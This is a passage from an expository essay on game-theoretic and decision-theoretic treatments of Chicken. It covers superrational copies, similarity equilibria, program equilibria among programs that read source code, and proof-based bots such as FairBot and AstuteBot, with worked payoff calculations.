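| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − f |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − f |
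| Both | 0 | 0 |

(The second row assumes that the traveller who follows EDT, seeing nothing to choose between the cities, simply decides on Aleppo.)

The follower of EDT does better only in the third row, which is Ahmed's case. According to the post, indecision isn't stable there. Someone who remains undecided is sure to meet Death, so indecision is worth 0, while each city on its own still looks worth about 5. A decision to buy the coin isn't stable either, because a traveller who expects to buy it no longer thinks Death has foreseen his city, and could save the fee by just going to Aleppo.

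The post illustrates that last point with a version in which the traveller must now give up his arms to buy the coin. If he is confident that he will make this trade, he can keep his arms and have the same chance of surviving by going straight to Aleppo. The post concludes that CDT may permit no choice in this case, and suggests that one could then rank the unstable states by their value, which puts buying the coin first.

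Lu (2018) also defends CDT in *On Dicing with Death*, by examining Death's predictive power and the presence of a costly randomiser among the options. *Cheating Death in Damascus* instead recommends FDT, using Ahmed's case to argue that followers of CDT consider too few of the ways in which outcomes might depend on their choices.

Chicken has its own version of Ahmed's case. Suppose Row can foresee how Column will break a tie and will copy her choice. For a small fee, Column can decide with a die instead, and Row can foresee the die's odds but not its result. If she goes Straight 10% of the time either way, the die raises her average payoff from −1 to −0.1, less the fee. Under CDT she won't pay, because when Row has a 10% chance of going Straight, each act already seems to be worth −0.1.

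The blog post's reply also applies here. If Column is undecided and Row will copy whatever she does, her indecision is worth −10r. Swerving then looks better than staying undecided whenever r is above zero, but once she is certain to swerve, going Straight looks better still. No state is stable, but certain swerving is worth the most, at 0, so she has no reason to roll the die.

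## Two drivers who reason exactly alike

In the last case Row matched Column's choice because he foresaw it. An exact copy of a driver chooses the same strategy as the original without foreseeing anything, because it reasons the same way. The two can use any strategy, including a mixed one if each has a die to roll, but they must both use the same one. Should a driver who knows this pick whichever shared strategy gives the best payoff?

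### The best strategy to share

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that she should. His main case was the Prisoner's Dilemma. If reasoning alone determines an answer, then all ideal reasoners in the same position must reach it, so they all cooperate or all defect. Each does better if all cooperate than if all defect, so they cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do so.

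He also checked whether they should randomise. In his game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1, so randomising does not help them.

In Chicken, suppose both drivers independently go Straight with probability r. With the standard payoffs, each expects −10r², as Column did when Row foresaw only her odds. This is highest when r is zero, so both swerve and get 0.

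With the high-prize payoffs, a win is worth more than a loss costs. Each has probability r(1 − r), so each driver expects

3r(1 − r) − r(1 − r) − 10r² = 2r − 12r².

This is highest at r = 1/12, where it equals 1/12. The drivers crash once in 144 meetings, and exactly one of them wins in about 15% of meetings. The third row of the table uses the payoffs from Aumann's three-card example, in which both drivers get 6 if they swerve.

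| Payoffs | Mixed equilibrium: goes Straight | Mixed equilibrium: expects | Best shared strategy: goes Straight | Best shared strategy: expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | −0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| High prize | 25% | −0.25 | 8.3% | 0.083 |
| Aumann's example | 33.3% | 4.67 | 0% | 6 |

In Aumann's example the copies do better than two ordinary players with a referee, whose cards could give each of them at most 5.25.

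Copies should mix if the winner's and loser's payoffs add up to more than twice what each driver gets when both swerve. When r is small, a crash is much rarer than a meeting in which exactly one driver goes Straight, and each driver is equally likely to win such a meeting. A small chance of going Straight is therefore worthwhile if the average of the winner's and loser's payoffs is higher than the payoff when both swerve. With the high prize, that average is 1 and the payoff when both swerve is 0. With the standard payoffs, both are 0, so mixing brings no gain to offset the crashes.

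How bad the crash is affects only how often they go Straight. In the notation used earlier, with w for winning, −l for swerving alone, −c for the crash and 0 for a tie, the best shared probability is

r = (w − l) / 2(w − l + c)

whenever w is larger than l. This is always less than half the probability in the mixed equilibrium. A driver in the mixed equilibrium weighs only the risk to herself, but a driver who shares her strategy with a copy also suffers whenever the copy goes Straight.

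Hofstadter's example of superrational players choosing at random is the "Platonia Dilemma". A trillionaire will give a billion dollars to one of twenty people if that person alone sends a telegram. The twenty cannot communicate. If all of them or none of them send a telegram, nobody wins, so each should send one with probability 1/20. This gives each person a little under a 2% chance of the money.

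### How each theory treats a copy

A driver who follows EDT treats her own act as evidence of what the copy does, so Straight is worth −10 to her and Swerve is worth 0. If she can also roll a die, she compares the odds she might use, assuming that the copy uses the same odds. This is the same calculation as above, so it gives the same answers.

Under FDT, she chooses the output of the procedure that she and the copy share, and that output can be a probability of going Straight. The numbers are the same as under EDT, but she relies on the shared procedure rather than on what her act indicates. The LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* finds the core of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, in Hofstadter's remark that his puzzle called for reasoning, not choice.

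A driver who follows CDT rejects the calculation because her choice doesn't cause her copy's. Her deliberation can settle only at the mixed equilibrium, as it did when Row foresaw and matched her choice. Two copies who follow CDT and go Straight with the equilibrium probability therefore get only the equilibrium payoffs.

A thought experiment by the psychologist Rich Shiffrin and colleagues makes the disagreement easier to see. One person makes Row's decision, takes a drug that erases her short-term memory, and then makes Column's. She knows about the arrangement, but at each sitting she can't tell what she did at the other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a group of exact copies as a single absent-minded agent. When such an agent considers a change of strategy, EDT-style reasoning assumes the change happens at every sitting, while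 CDT-style reasoning assumes it happens only at the present one.

### "I could still go Straight"

Most people's first objection to the superrational answer is that the other driver's choice is already settled. If the copy is going to swerve, a driver who goes Straight will win, whatever she and the copy have in common. Hofstadter's friend Sidney Nagel said much the same about the Prisoner's Dilemma. He lost sleep looking for a justification for cooperating, but defected because he thought his choice wouldn't affect anybody else.

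Hofstadter replies with an analogy to long division. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If one of them first writes 49 and then finds her mistake, correcting it doesn't change the answers other children have already sealed in envelopes, but it does change what she believes those answers are. In the same way, a driver whose reasoning leads her to go Straight should conclude that her copy has made the same choice.

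He adds that hoping for an exception is self-defeating. His example is a music lover who must miss one of two concerts and wishes that Jane, whose taste matches his exactly, would go to that one and report back. But the closer their tastes are, the surer he can be that Jane will choose the same concert. If she chooses the other one, her taste differs from his and her report is less useful to him. Similarly, a driver who hopes to beat her copy is hoping that it isn't an exact copy.

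This establishes that the copies will choose the same strategy, but a defender of CDT can agree with that. Both copies could reason their way to the mixed equilibrium, each correctly expecting the other to do the same. Two copies who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma have also chosen the same strategy. CDT's defender disputes Hofstadter's next step, which is to compare the shared strategies and take the one with the best result. His arithmetic example doesn't support that step, because a child dividing 507 by 13 doesn't choose an answer by comparing how good the results would be if everybody gave it.

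The argument for this step is that a driver cannot go Straight while her copy swerves. If she follows CDT, she gives that outcome weight when she evaluates going Straight, even though she knows it never happens between exact copies who choose between the two pure acts. Defenders of CDT reply that this reflects the sort of reasoner she is, and that she should judge an act by what it causes. The two sides agree about everything that will happen on the road. The superrational side seems to have the better case against an exact copy, because the copy shares all of the driver's reasoning and she cannot outthink it, but its case is weaker against a driver who is merely similar.

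Hofstadter's experiment shows that real people can fall well short of being copies of one another. He wrote to twenty friends, told them they were all very bright, and asked each to choose one letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to use in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other nineteen. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each.

Some of the six had reasons that Hofstadter thought were wrong, and one had tossed a coin. Another friend, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate, and defected because of that estimate. He was nearly right about the others. He had used his own thinking to predict theirs, but he left his final decision to defect out of the prediction.

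### After a bad roll

With the high prize, the superrational driver rolls a twelve-sided die and goes Straight only on a 12. If she rolls a 5 and her copy sticks to the plan, the copy swerves 11 times out of 12, so her average payoff would be about 1.92 from going Straight and about −0.08 from swerving. She therefore has a strong reason to ignore the die, whereas in the mixed equilibrium she would be indifferent between the two moves.

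Hofstadter considered this objection in the Platonia Dilemma, where a person who rolls badly has nothing to lose by sending the telegram anyway. He replied that someone who would ignore a bad roll had never decided to follow the die. For those who distrust their own willpower, he imagined a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result.

There is a further objection to ignoring a bad roll when the drivers are copies. If the driver ignores a 5, her copy will ignore its own bad roll for the same reason, and then they crash. This is enough to stop her from simply going Straight, but not from rolling again. Suppose she follows EDT, takes her bad roll into account, and assumes her copy would do the same after a bad roll of its own. A second roll with a 4.9% chance of Straight then improves her expected payoff from −0.083 to about −0.057. But drivers who plan to roll again like this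 expect only 0.059 before the first roll, compared with 0.083 if they keep to the original plan.

The second roll looks good because she has seen a 5, which rules out the meetings in which she rolls a 12 and crashes into a copy that has rolled badly and tried again. Before the first roll, she would have taken those crashes into account. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, EDT and CDT both choose the best act given the agent's present beliefs. A driver who follows UDT keeps to her original policy, so she swerves after a 5 and needs no special button.

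### Drivers who are only partly alike

Some superrational plans can fail if the players have even a small doubt that they all reason alike. Hofstadter describes a dilemma, invented by Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. A player who suspects that someone might waver begins to waver herself, realises that the others are probably doing the same, and ends up pressing. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt".

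In Chicken, the same kind of doubt tends to correct itself. A driver who notices herself wavering towards Straight, and infers that the other driver is wavering too, has a new reason to swerve. So we should expect a gradual change rather than a collapse as the drivers become less alike.

Kundu and colleagues define partial likeness precisely in order to describe how language models respond to similarity scores. Suppose both players use the same strategy and one of them considers a change. The other player makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps the original strategy. The shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no change is worthwhile under this assumption. When b is 0, this is the ordinary condition for a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. When b is 1, a similarity equilibrium is the best strategy for both players to share.

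To apply this to Chicken with the standard payoffs, let p be the current probability of going Straight and q the probability that a driver is thinking of switching to. The other driver then goes Straight with probability

m = bq + (1 − b)p.

If one driver goes Straight with probability q and the other with probability m, the first expects q(1 − m) − (1 − q)m − 10qm, which simplifies to q − m − 10qm. Substituting for m gives

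(1 − b)q − (1 − b)p − 10bq² − 10(1 − b)pq.

The slope of this with respect to q is (1 − b) − 20bq − 10(1 − b)p. In equilibrium the driver must have no reason to move away from p, so the slope must be zero when q equals p:

1 − b = 20bp + 10(1 − b)p = 10(1 + b)p.

The probability of going Straight is therefore

p = (1 − b) / 10(1 + b).

For any b above zero, the expression curves downwards in q, so this is a maximum. The result agrees with Kundu and colleagues, who use the same payoffs and give the probability of swerving as (9 + 11b) / (10(1 + b)), because the two fractions add up to 1.

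The same steps with the high-prize payoffs give p = (3 − b) / [12(1 + b)], which falls from 25% at b = 0, the mixed equilibrium, to 1/12 (about 8%) at b = 1, where the drivers are exact copies.

| Similarity b | Standard: goes Straight | Standard: expects | High prize: goes Straight | High prize: expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −0.1 | 25% | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | −0.011 | 13.9% | 0.046 |
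| 0.9 | 0.5% | −0.0003 | 9.2% | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 8.3% | 0.083 |

Drivers who are only half alike avoid almost nine tenths of the loss in the standard game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kundu and colleagues use, players switch abruptly from always defecting when b is below 0.5 to always cooperating when it is above 0.5.

With the standard payoffs, mutual swerving is an equilibrium only when b is exactly 1. Suppose both drivers always swerve and one considers going Straight with a small probability q. Her expected gain is (1 − b)q − 10bq². The first term comes from meetings in which the other driver still always swerves, so she wins whenever she goes Straight. The second comes from crashes, which happen only when both drivers have made the change and both go Straight. Halving q halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter, so if b is even slightly below 1, a small enough q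 gives her a positive expected gain.

The gain is tiny, though, so for practical purposes two drivers who are 90% alike both swerve. At b = 0.9, the best deviation is to go Straight about 0.56% of the time, which gains less than 0.0003. It also requires a driver to randomize with very small probabilities. A driver who can only swerve or go Straight would gain 1 − 11b by switching from mutual swerving to Straight, so she has no incentive to switch when b is at least 1/11.

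The weak point is what b stands for. Kundu and colleagues say that a causal decision theorist who sees the similarity as mere correlation will reject the concept whatever the score. They offer it as a description of behaviour and leave open whether it describes ideal rationality. Even a driver who accepts EDT needs b to measure how likely the other driver is to follow her when she changes her mind about this choice, and agreement on other matters may not be good evidence of that. Some symmetric games also have no similarity equilibrium for any b between 0 and 1, but every symmetric two-player game with two actions has one.

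An earlier proposal avoids the dispute with CDT. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each player submits a rule for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each rule receives a noisy measure of how different the two rules are. A rule cooperates if the measured difference is at or below a threshold. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that the noise adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to the measured difference. If both players set the threshold at 1, both always cooperate.

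A player who lowers her threshold to 0.9 makes the rules differ by 0.1. Her rule then defects 20% of the time and the other rule defects 10% of the time, so she gains 0.2 and loses 0.3. A CDT player can accept this argument because changing her threshold causes the other rule to react.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove that, for suitable measures of difference, the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is unique and treats both players alike. The proof requires each action to add a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. Chicken doesn't meet this condition, because going Straight instead of swerving raises a driver's payoff by 1 if the other driver swerves and lowers it by 9 if the other driver goes Straight.

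### How copies can take different roles

With the high prize, two exact copies have an expected payoff of 1/12 each, but a fair traffic light would give them 1 each. They can't decide by reasoning which of them goes Straight, because any argument that leads one to go Straight leads the other to do the same. Private dice let them choose differently by chance, but neither knows how the other's die has landed. If each goes Straight with probability 1/12, they choose differently in only 22 out of 144 meetings on average.

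They could do much better if they could see each other's coin tosses before choosing. They would each toss a coin until one got heads and the other tails, and then the driver with heads would go Straight and the other would swerve. The chance that their tosses match ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If they have to choose without any such exchange, they need a label, meaning some difference in what they see, such as the lamps in the first section, where one driver sees red and the other green.

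A label helps the copies only once they settle on a rule for using it. According to LessWrong, Wei Dai, who invented UDT, found that his first version, now called UDT 1.0, could fail to settle on such a rule. It ignores the agent's observations when it estimates the value of an act, but it still chooses the act for each observation separately.

LessWrong illustrates the fault with a coin toss. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20. Someone simulates what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should obviously choose $20 in both cases. But a UDT 1.0 agent that expects its simulated counterpart to choose $10 will be paid only if it chooses $10 too, so it may end up with $10, depending on its starting beliefs.

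In Chicken the same fault could cause a crash. Suppose a driver with the high-prize payoffs is equally likely to see either colour. Averaged over the two roles, one driver going Straight alone is worth 1 to her, both swerving is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10. When deciding what to do on green, she thinks the driver on red will go Straight with probability x. Going Straight is then worth 1 − 11x and swerving is worth x, so she should go Straight if x is below 1/12. But the driver who sees red makes the same calculation about the driver on green. If their shared estimate is below 1/12, they both go Straight and crash, and if it is above 1/12, they both swerve and neither gets the prize.

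Wei Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the steps. Before looking at its input, the algorithm lists every possible rule from inputs to outputs and works out the expected utility of each. It picks the best rule, and only then looks at the input and does what the rule says. With two colours and two acts there are four rules:

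- always swerve, worth 0
- always go Straight, worth −10
- go Straight on green and swerve on red, worth 1
- go Straight on red and swerve on green, worth 1

The last two rules are tied, but this doesn't matter between copies, because each runs the same procedure on the same list. If the procedure takes the first of the best rules, both copies take the same one. Two strangers could understand the list equally well and still break the tie in opposite ways, so they need a convention. The method takes a lot of computation when there are many possible observations, because the number of rules doubles with each one. Twenty colours would give over a million rules.

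Once both drivers have the rule, even CDT tells them to follow it, as it would at the traffic light. The twelve-sided die was different because each driver had to hold back from going Straight even though it looked better.

### Superrationality without symmetry

Hofstadter's method compares the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, which makes sense only if the players' positions are interchangeable. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) extends it to games without that symmetry. He assumes that each player would correctly anticipate the other's strategy whatever it was, so a change by one player could change the other's choice too. His method uses only pure strategies and each player's ranking of the outcomes, which must have no ties.

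The procedure first finds the best payoff that each player can guarantee herself and eliminates every outcome that gives someone less than her guarantee. It then recalculates the guarantees using only the remaining outcomes, and continues until at most one is left. Fourny proves that if an outcome survives, it is unique, and no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. In symmetric games, the surviving outcome matches Hofstadter's answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first round removes the two outcomes in which only one player defects, and the second removes mutual defection, leaving mutual cooperation.

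One of Fourny's examples is an asymmetric game in which each player has three strategies. Its Nash equilibrium gives Row a payoff of 5 and Column a payoff of 6. The first round of elimination leaves that outcome and two others. The second leaves only one of those two others, in which Row gets 6 and Column gets 8.

In Chicken, the procedure eliminates every outcome. Each driver can guarantee −1 by swerving, so the first round removes only the crash. Straight then seems to guarantee each driver 1, because the only remaining outcome in which she goes Straight is the one where she wins. No outcome gives both drivers 1, so the second round removes all the remaining outcomes.

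## Two programs that read each other's source code

Two drivers can only guess how alike they are, but a program can check by reading another program's text. Suppose Row and Column each write a program to drive for them. A referee gives each program the other's text, and each program then outputs Swerve, Straight, or a probability of going Straight. The payoffs are those of Chicken. Game theorists call this a program game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game.

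Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988), Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) independently came up with the idea of programs that read each other's source code. *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz's paper, builds on John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. All four found the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate.

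### A program that does the opposite

The obvious program for Chicken runs the other program and then plays the opposite move. This works well against a program that always swerves or always goes Straight, but against a copy of itself it never finishes. Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on, so neither program ever outputs a move. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out the same regress between two programs that simulate each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

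A faster computer wouldn't help. Both programs' instructions can be satisfied only if one program goes Straight and the other swerves. But a deterministic program, which uses no random numbers, always gives the same output for the same input. These two programs have the same text and read the same text, so they would have to make the same move. Any deterministic program that finishes against its own copy therefore ends with both swerving or both crashing.

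The programs can avoid this if each can check which player it represents. Tennenholtz's programming language has an index variable that equals 1 in the first player's program and 2 in the second's. The same program, "If my index is 1, go Straight; otherwise swerve", then goes straight in the first car and swerves in the second. The index is a label that lets exact copies take different roles, as the red and green lamps do.

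### What each player can guarantee

Row can guarantee himself at least −1 by swerving, and Column can hold him to −1 by always going Straight. Tennenholtz calls this payoff the threat point. It is still −1 with the high prize, because a driver can't win the prize against an opponent who always goes Straight.

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any pair of payoffs that independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the threat point. Economists call such results folk theorems. The familiar ones concern repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds. In a program game a single round is enough, because each program can detect a change in the other's source code before either player moves.

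In his proof, all the players submit the same program, which lists a strategy for each of them and a punishment for each possible deviator. If the texts match, each program plays its listed strategy. If one text differs, the other programs punish the player who submitted it, limiting that player's payoff to the threat point.

With the standard payoffs, the theorem allows any pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least −1 and the total is at most 0. That includes 0 each, 1 for one player and −1 for the other, and even −1 each, so the theorem is of very little use for predicting what will happen.

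With the high prize, independent strategies can give the two players equal payoffs of at most 1/12 each, which is what exact copies get. A fair traffic light gives them 1 each, so a theorem limited to independent strategies leaves out the best fair outcome. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* credits Kalai and colleagues with a folk theorem that also covers correlated play.

### Three program equilibria

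In the first equilibrium, both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to this one, swerve. Otherwise, go Straight." Both swerve and get 0. If Row submitted anything else, Column's program would go Straight and Row would get −1 at best.

A player can't abandon a submitted program when the threat must be carried out, whereas Column could abandon the vow in the sequential game. A player who follows CDT can accept this equilibrium, just as she could accept the one with similarity thresholds.

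In the second, Row submits a program that always goes Straight, and Column submits one that does the opposite of whatever it reads. Row gets 1 and Column gets −1. Row already has the best payoff in the game, and Column can't do better than swerve because Row's program goes Straight whatever she submits. Column gains nothing by reading Row's program, and Row wins without reading hers, much like Kahn's driver in dark glasses.

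The third equilibrium is a lottery. Before submitting, each player tosses a fair coin and writes the result into the program as a 0 or a 1. Apart from that bit, both submit the same text:

- If the other program differs from this one in anything but its bit, go Straight.
- If the two bits are equal, player 1 goes Straight and player 2 swerves.
- If the two bits differ, player 2 goes Straight and player 1 swerves.

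With the high prize, each player's expected payoff is 1, as with the traffic light, but without an outside signal. Neither player can gain by choosing a bit instead of tossing a coin for it, because if the other player's bit is fair, the bits match half the time either way. The players only need to keep their bits hidden from each other until both programs are submitted.

If the programs have no index, each player can write a random number from 1 to 1,001 into its program, and the programs treat the numbers as points on a circle. The program whose number is up to 500 steps ahead of the other's goes Straight, and the other swerves. This is rock-paper-scissors with 1,001 shapes. The programs tie in only one game in 1,001 on average, and then both swerve. The method is consistent with the rule about copies, because the two texts differ unless the numbers match.

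### Two texts that differ

The first program works only if the two texts match exactly. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that even small differences break the arrangement. One programmer may leave an extra space, or write "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate" where the other wrote the same rule with the cooperate case first.

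In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this failure only deprives the players of the gain they had hoped for. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Two mismatched programs both defect, so each player gets 1, the same as without programs.

In Chicken, two equality programs whose texts differ both go Straight, and each player gets −10, a hundred times the loss in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose Row knows that Column will submit an equality program, and thinks the texts will match with probability m. Row's expected payoff is −10(1 − m) if he submits an equality program too, and −1 if he submits a program that always swerves. He should submit the equality program only if he is at least 90% sure that the texts match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corresponding program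 does at least as well as plain defection against another equality program, however unlikely a match is.

The players also choose their programs without seeing each other's choice, so they are in a simultaneous game again. Suppose each considers two programs. One is an equality program in the player's own words. The other is a cautious simulator, which runs the opposing program for up to a million steps and does the opposite of what it sees, or swerves if it gets no answer in time. Two simulators both run out of time and swerve. The payoffs are:

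| | Column: simulator | Column: equality program |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: simulator** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: equality program** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is the original table, with the simulator in place of Swerve and the equality program in place of Straight. If the players had agreed on the equality program's wording, the bottom right cell would be 0, 0, and the equality program would be the better choice whatever the other player did. Oesterheld says that players can sometimes talk beforehand. If they can't, each would like to publish a program before the other has written one, which could start a race to commit.

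The crash comes from Tennenholtz's general method, which uses the harshest punishment available, but Chicken doesn't need one that harsh. Suppose both players submit "Swerve if the texts are identical; otherwise go Straight 10% of the time". A player who submits anything else expects −0.1 at best, so both swerving is still an equilibrium. But if the texts fail to match by accident, each player expects −0.1 instead of −10. (Any probability of at least 1/11 removes the gain from deviating.) The players still lose the benefit of the agreement, but they are no worse off than in the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game.

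### Simulation that stops

A program that responds to what the other program does, rather than how it is written, would avoid the problem of wording. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) does this by simulation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. The random chance of stopping at each step keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

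When two such programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain is certain to end. If ε is 1%, the chain takes 99 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

In Chicken, Swerve replaces cooperation. The innermost program in the chain swerves, each program above it copies that move, and both players get 0, even if their programs are in different languages.

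The program that does the opposite can use the same trick, but the result is poor. Suppose it swerves with probability ε and otherwise does the opposite of what it sees in the simulation. If x is its probability of going Straight against another such program, then

x = (1 − ε)(1 − x).

With ε at 1%, x is about 49.7%. About a quarter of the programs' meetings end in a collision, and each player's expected payoff is about −2.5. The programs now finish running, but each chooses its move almost as if by tossing a coin.

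Is it an equilibrium for both players to submit the copying program? Suppose Column does, and Row submits a program that goes Straight with probability q. Column's program copies his with probability 1 − ε, so he is in the same position as a driver whose opponent is only partly alike, with similarity b = 1 − ε. He expects

εq − 10(1 − ε)q².

As before, he can do slightly better than 0 if q is small enough, so strictly speaking both players copying isn't an equilibrium. With ε at 1%, he does best by going Straight about once in 2,000 games, which gains him 0.0000025.

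Oesterheld remarks in his 2022 paper that facing this program is "like playing against a copy".

His Prisoner's Dilemma has no such gap. A player who defects a little more often gains 1 each time the other still cooperates and loses 3 each time the other copies the defection. In standard Chicken, winning gains 1 and swerving alone loses 1, so when q is small the gain and loss cancel except for the effect of ε, which then determines the better choice.

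With the high prize, winning is worth 3 and swerving alone still loses only 1. Row then does best by going Straight about one time in twelve, for an expected payoff of about 1/12, just as he would against an exact copy. Being copied is too mild a punishment to make him always swerve.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, design programs that respond to a longer simulated history. Each program uses random numbers to decide how many earlier "time steps" to simulate, works out what all the programs do at each step, and responds to all of those actions.

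This doesn't necessarily make a deviation easier to catch. A program that deviates with probability q can use the same random number at every simulated step, so it deviates at all of them or none. The other program then detects the deviation with probability at most q. Applied to Chicken, Cooper and colleagues' results show that two of these programs can't sustain mutual swerving with the high prize unless they share a source of random numbers. Tennenholtz's equality program can sustain it because it compares the programs' text and so catches every deviation.

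If the programs do share random numbers, they can all simulate the same number of steps and use the shared numbers to decide who goes Straight. Private random numbers would make it hard to tell a deviation from bad luck, so each program punishes an opponent that uses them. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any payoffs that a joint lottery can produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than the threat point. In high-prize Chicken, those payoffs include 1 for each player, which the programs can reach by using the shared numbers as a traffic light. The programs also need to store the results of earlier simulations, because otherwise they repeat so many that the expected running time can be infinite.

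### Programs that look for proofs

Another way to find out what a program will do is to prove it. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. (Logicians can translate a statement about a program's output into a statement about numbers.)

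When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperating and both defecting look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, determines which outcome occurs. Suppose a set of axioms can prove, for some statement, "If there is a proof of this statement, then it is true." According to the theorem, the axioms can then prove the statement itself.

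If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each program's search would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. This conditional is itself provable from the axioms, using only the programs' definitions. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that both FairBots cooperate. Each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

A version of FairBot for Chicken swerves if it can prove that the other program swerves against it, and otherwise goes Straight. By the same argument, two such programs both swerve. FairBot goes Straight against any program that sometimes goes Straight against it, because no sound axioms could prove that the program swerves. So no opponent can get more than 0, and both players submitting FairBot is an equilibrium, without the tiny gap left by simulation. The two programs don't need identical code or even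 the same programming language.

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. But Barasz and colleagues note that the results still hold if each program checks only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough.

The online post *Modal Chicken* instead looks for programs that swerve against themselves and, against any other program, swerve only if the opponent doesn't. Its two simplest programs are SwerveBot, which always swerves, and NerveBot, which never does. CarefulBot is meant to do the opposite of its opponent, and AstuteBot is meant to exploit programs like CarefulBot. The post ends by acknowledging that all of it may be nonsense, so its claims need checking.

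There are two ways to write CarefulBot, because failing to prove that the other program swerves isn't the same as proving that it goes Straight. The first version goes Straight if it finds a proof that the other program swerves, and otherwise swerves. Suppose it faced its own copy and found such a proof. Both would then go Straight, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the axioms are sound, no such proof exists, so both swerve, as the post claims.

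The second version swerves if it finds a proof that the other program goes Straight, and otherwise goes Straight. The same reasoning rules out a proof here, so both programs go Straight and crash. The post's claims therefore depend on using the first version.

AstuteBot goes Straight if it can prove the statement "If there is a proof that I go Straight, the other program swerves." It uses stronger axioms, which include the assumption that the weaker ones don't contradict themselves. CarefulBot goes Straight only if it finds a proof that AstuteBot swerves. If there is a proof that AstuteBot goes Straight, there can't also be a proof that it swerves, unless the weaker axioms contradict themselves. The stronger axioms rule this out, so AstuteBot finds its proof and goes Straight. CarefulBot finds no proof that AstuteBot swerves, so it swerves and loses.

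To go Straight against NerveBot, AstuteBot would have to prove that there is no proof that AstuteBot goes Straight. If it found such a proof, it would go Straight, and this could be proved from the axioms by checking its search, which would be a contradiction. So it finds no such proof and swerves. It also swerves against itself, for a similar reason, and goes Straight against SwerveBot. With these definitions, all the post's claims are correct.

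The table adds FairBot and shows the standard payoff to the program on the left:

| | FairBot | CarefulBot | AstuteBot | NerveBot | SwerveBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 0 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| **CarefulBot** | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **AstuteBot** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **NerveBot** | −10 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| **SwerveBot** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

FairBot goes Straight and beats CarefulBot because it can't prove that CarefulBot will swerve. CarefulBot swerves because its own search for a proof fails. If Peano arithmetic could prove that a search of its own proofs fails, it would prove itself consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that it can't do that unless it is inconsistent.

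AstuteBot's extra reasoning helps it against CarefulBot, but NerveBot does just as well against CarefulBot without any reasoning. Two AstuteBots are not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to NerveBot and get 1 instead of 0. Among these five programs, the equilibria are FairBot against itself, and NerveBot against CarefulBot, AstuteBot or SwerveBot. A player can therefore safely submit FairBot if they expect FairBot, but should submit a program that swerves if they expect NerveBot.

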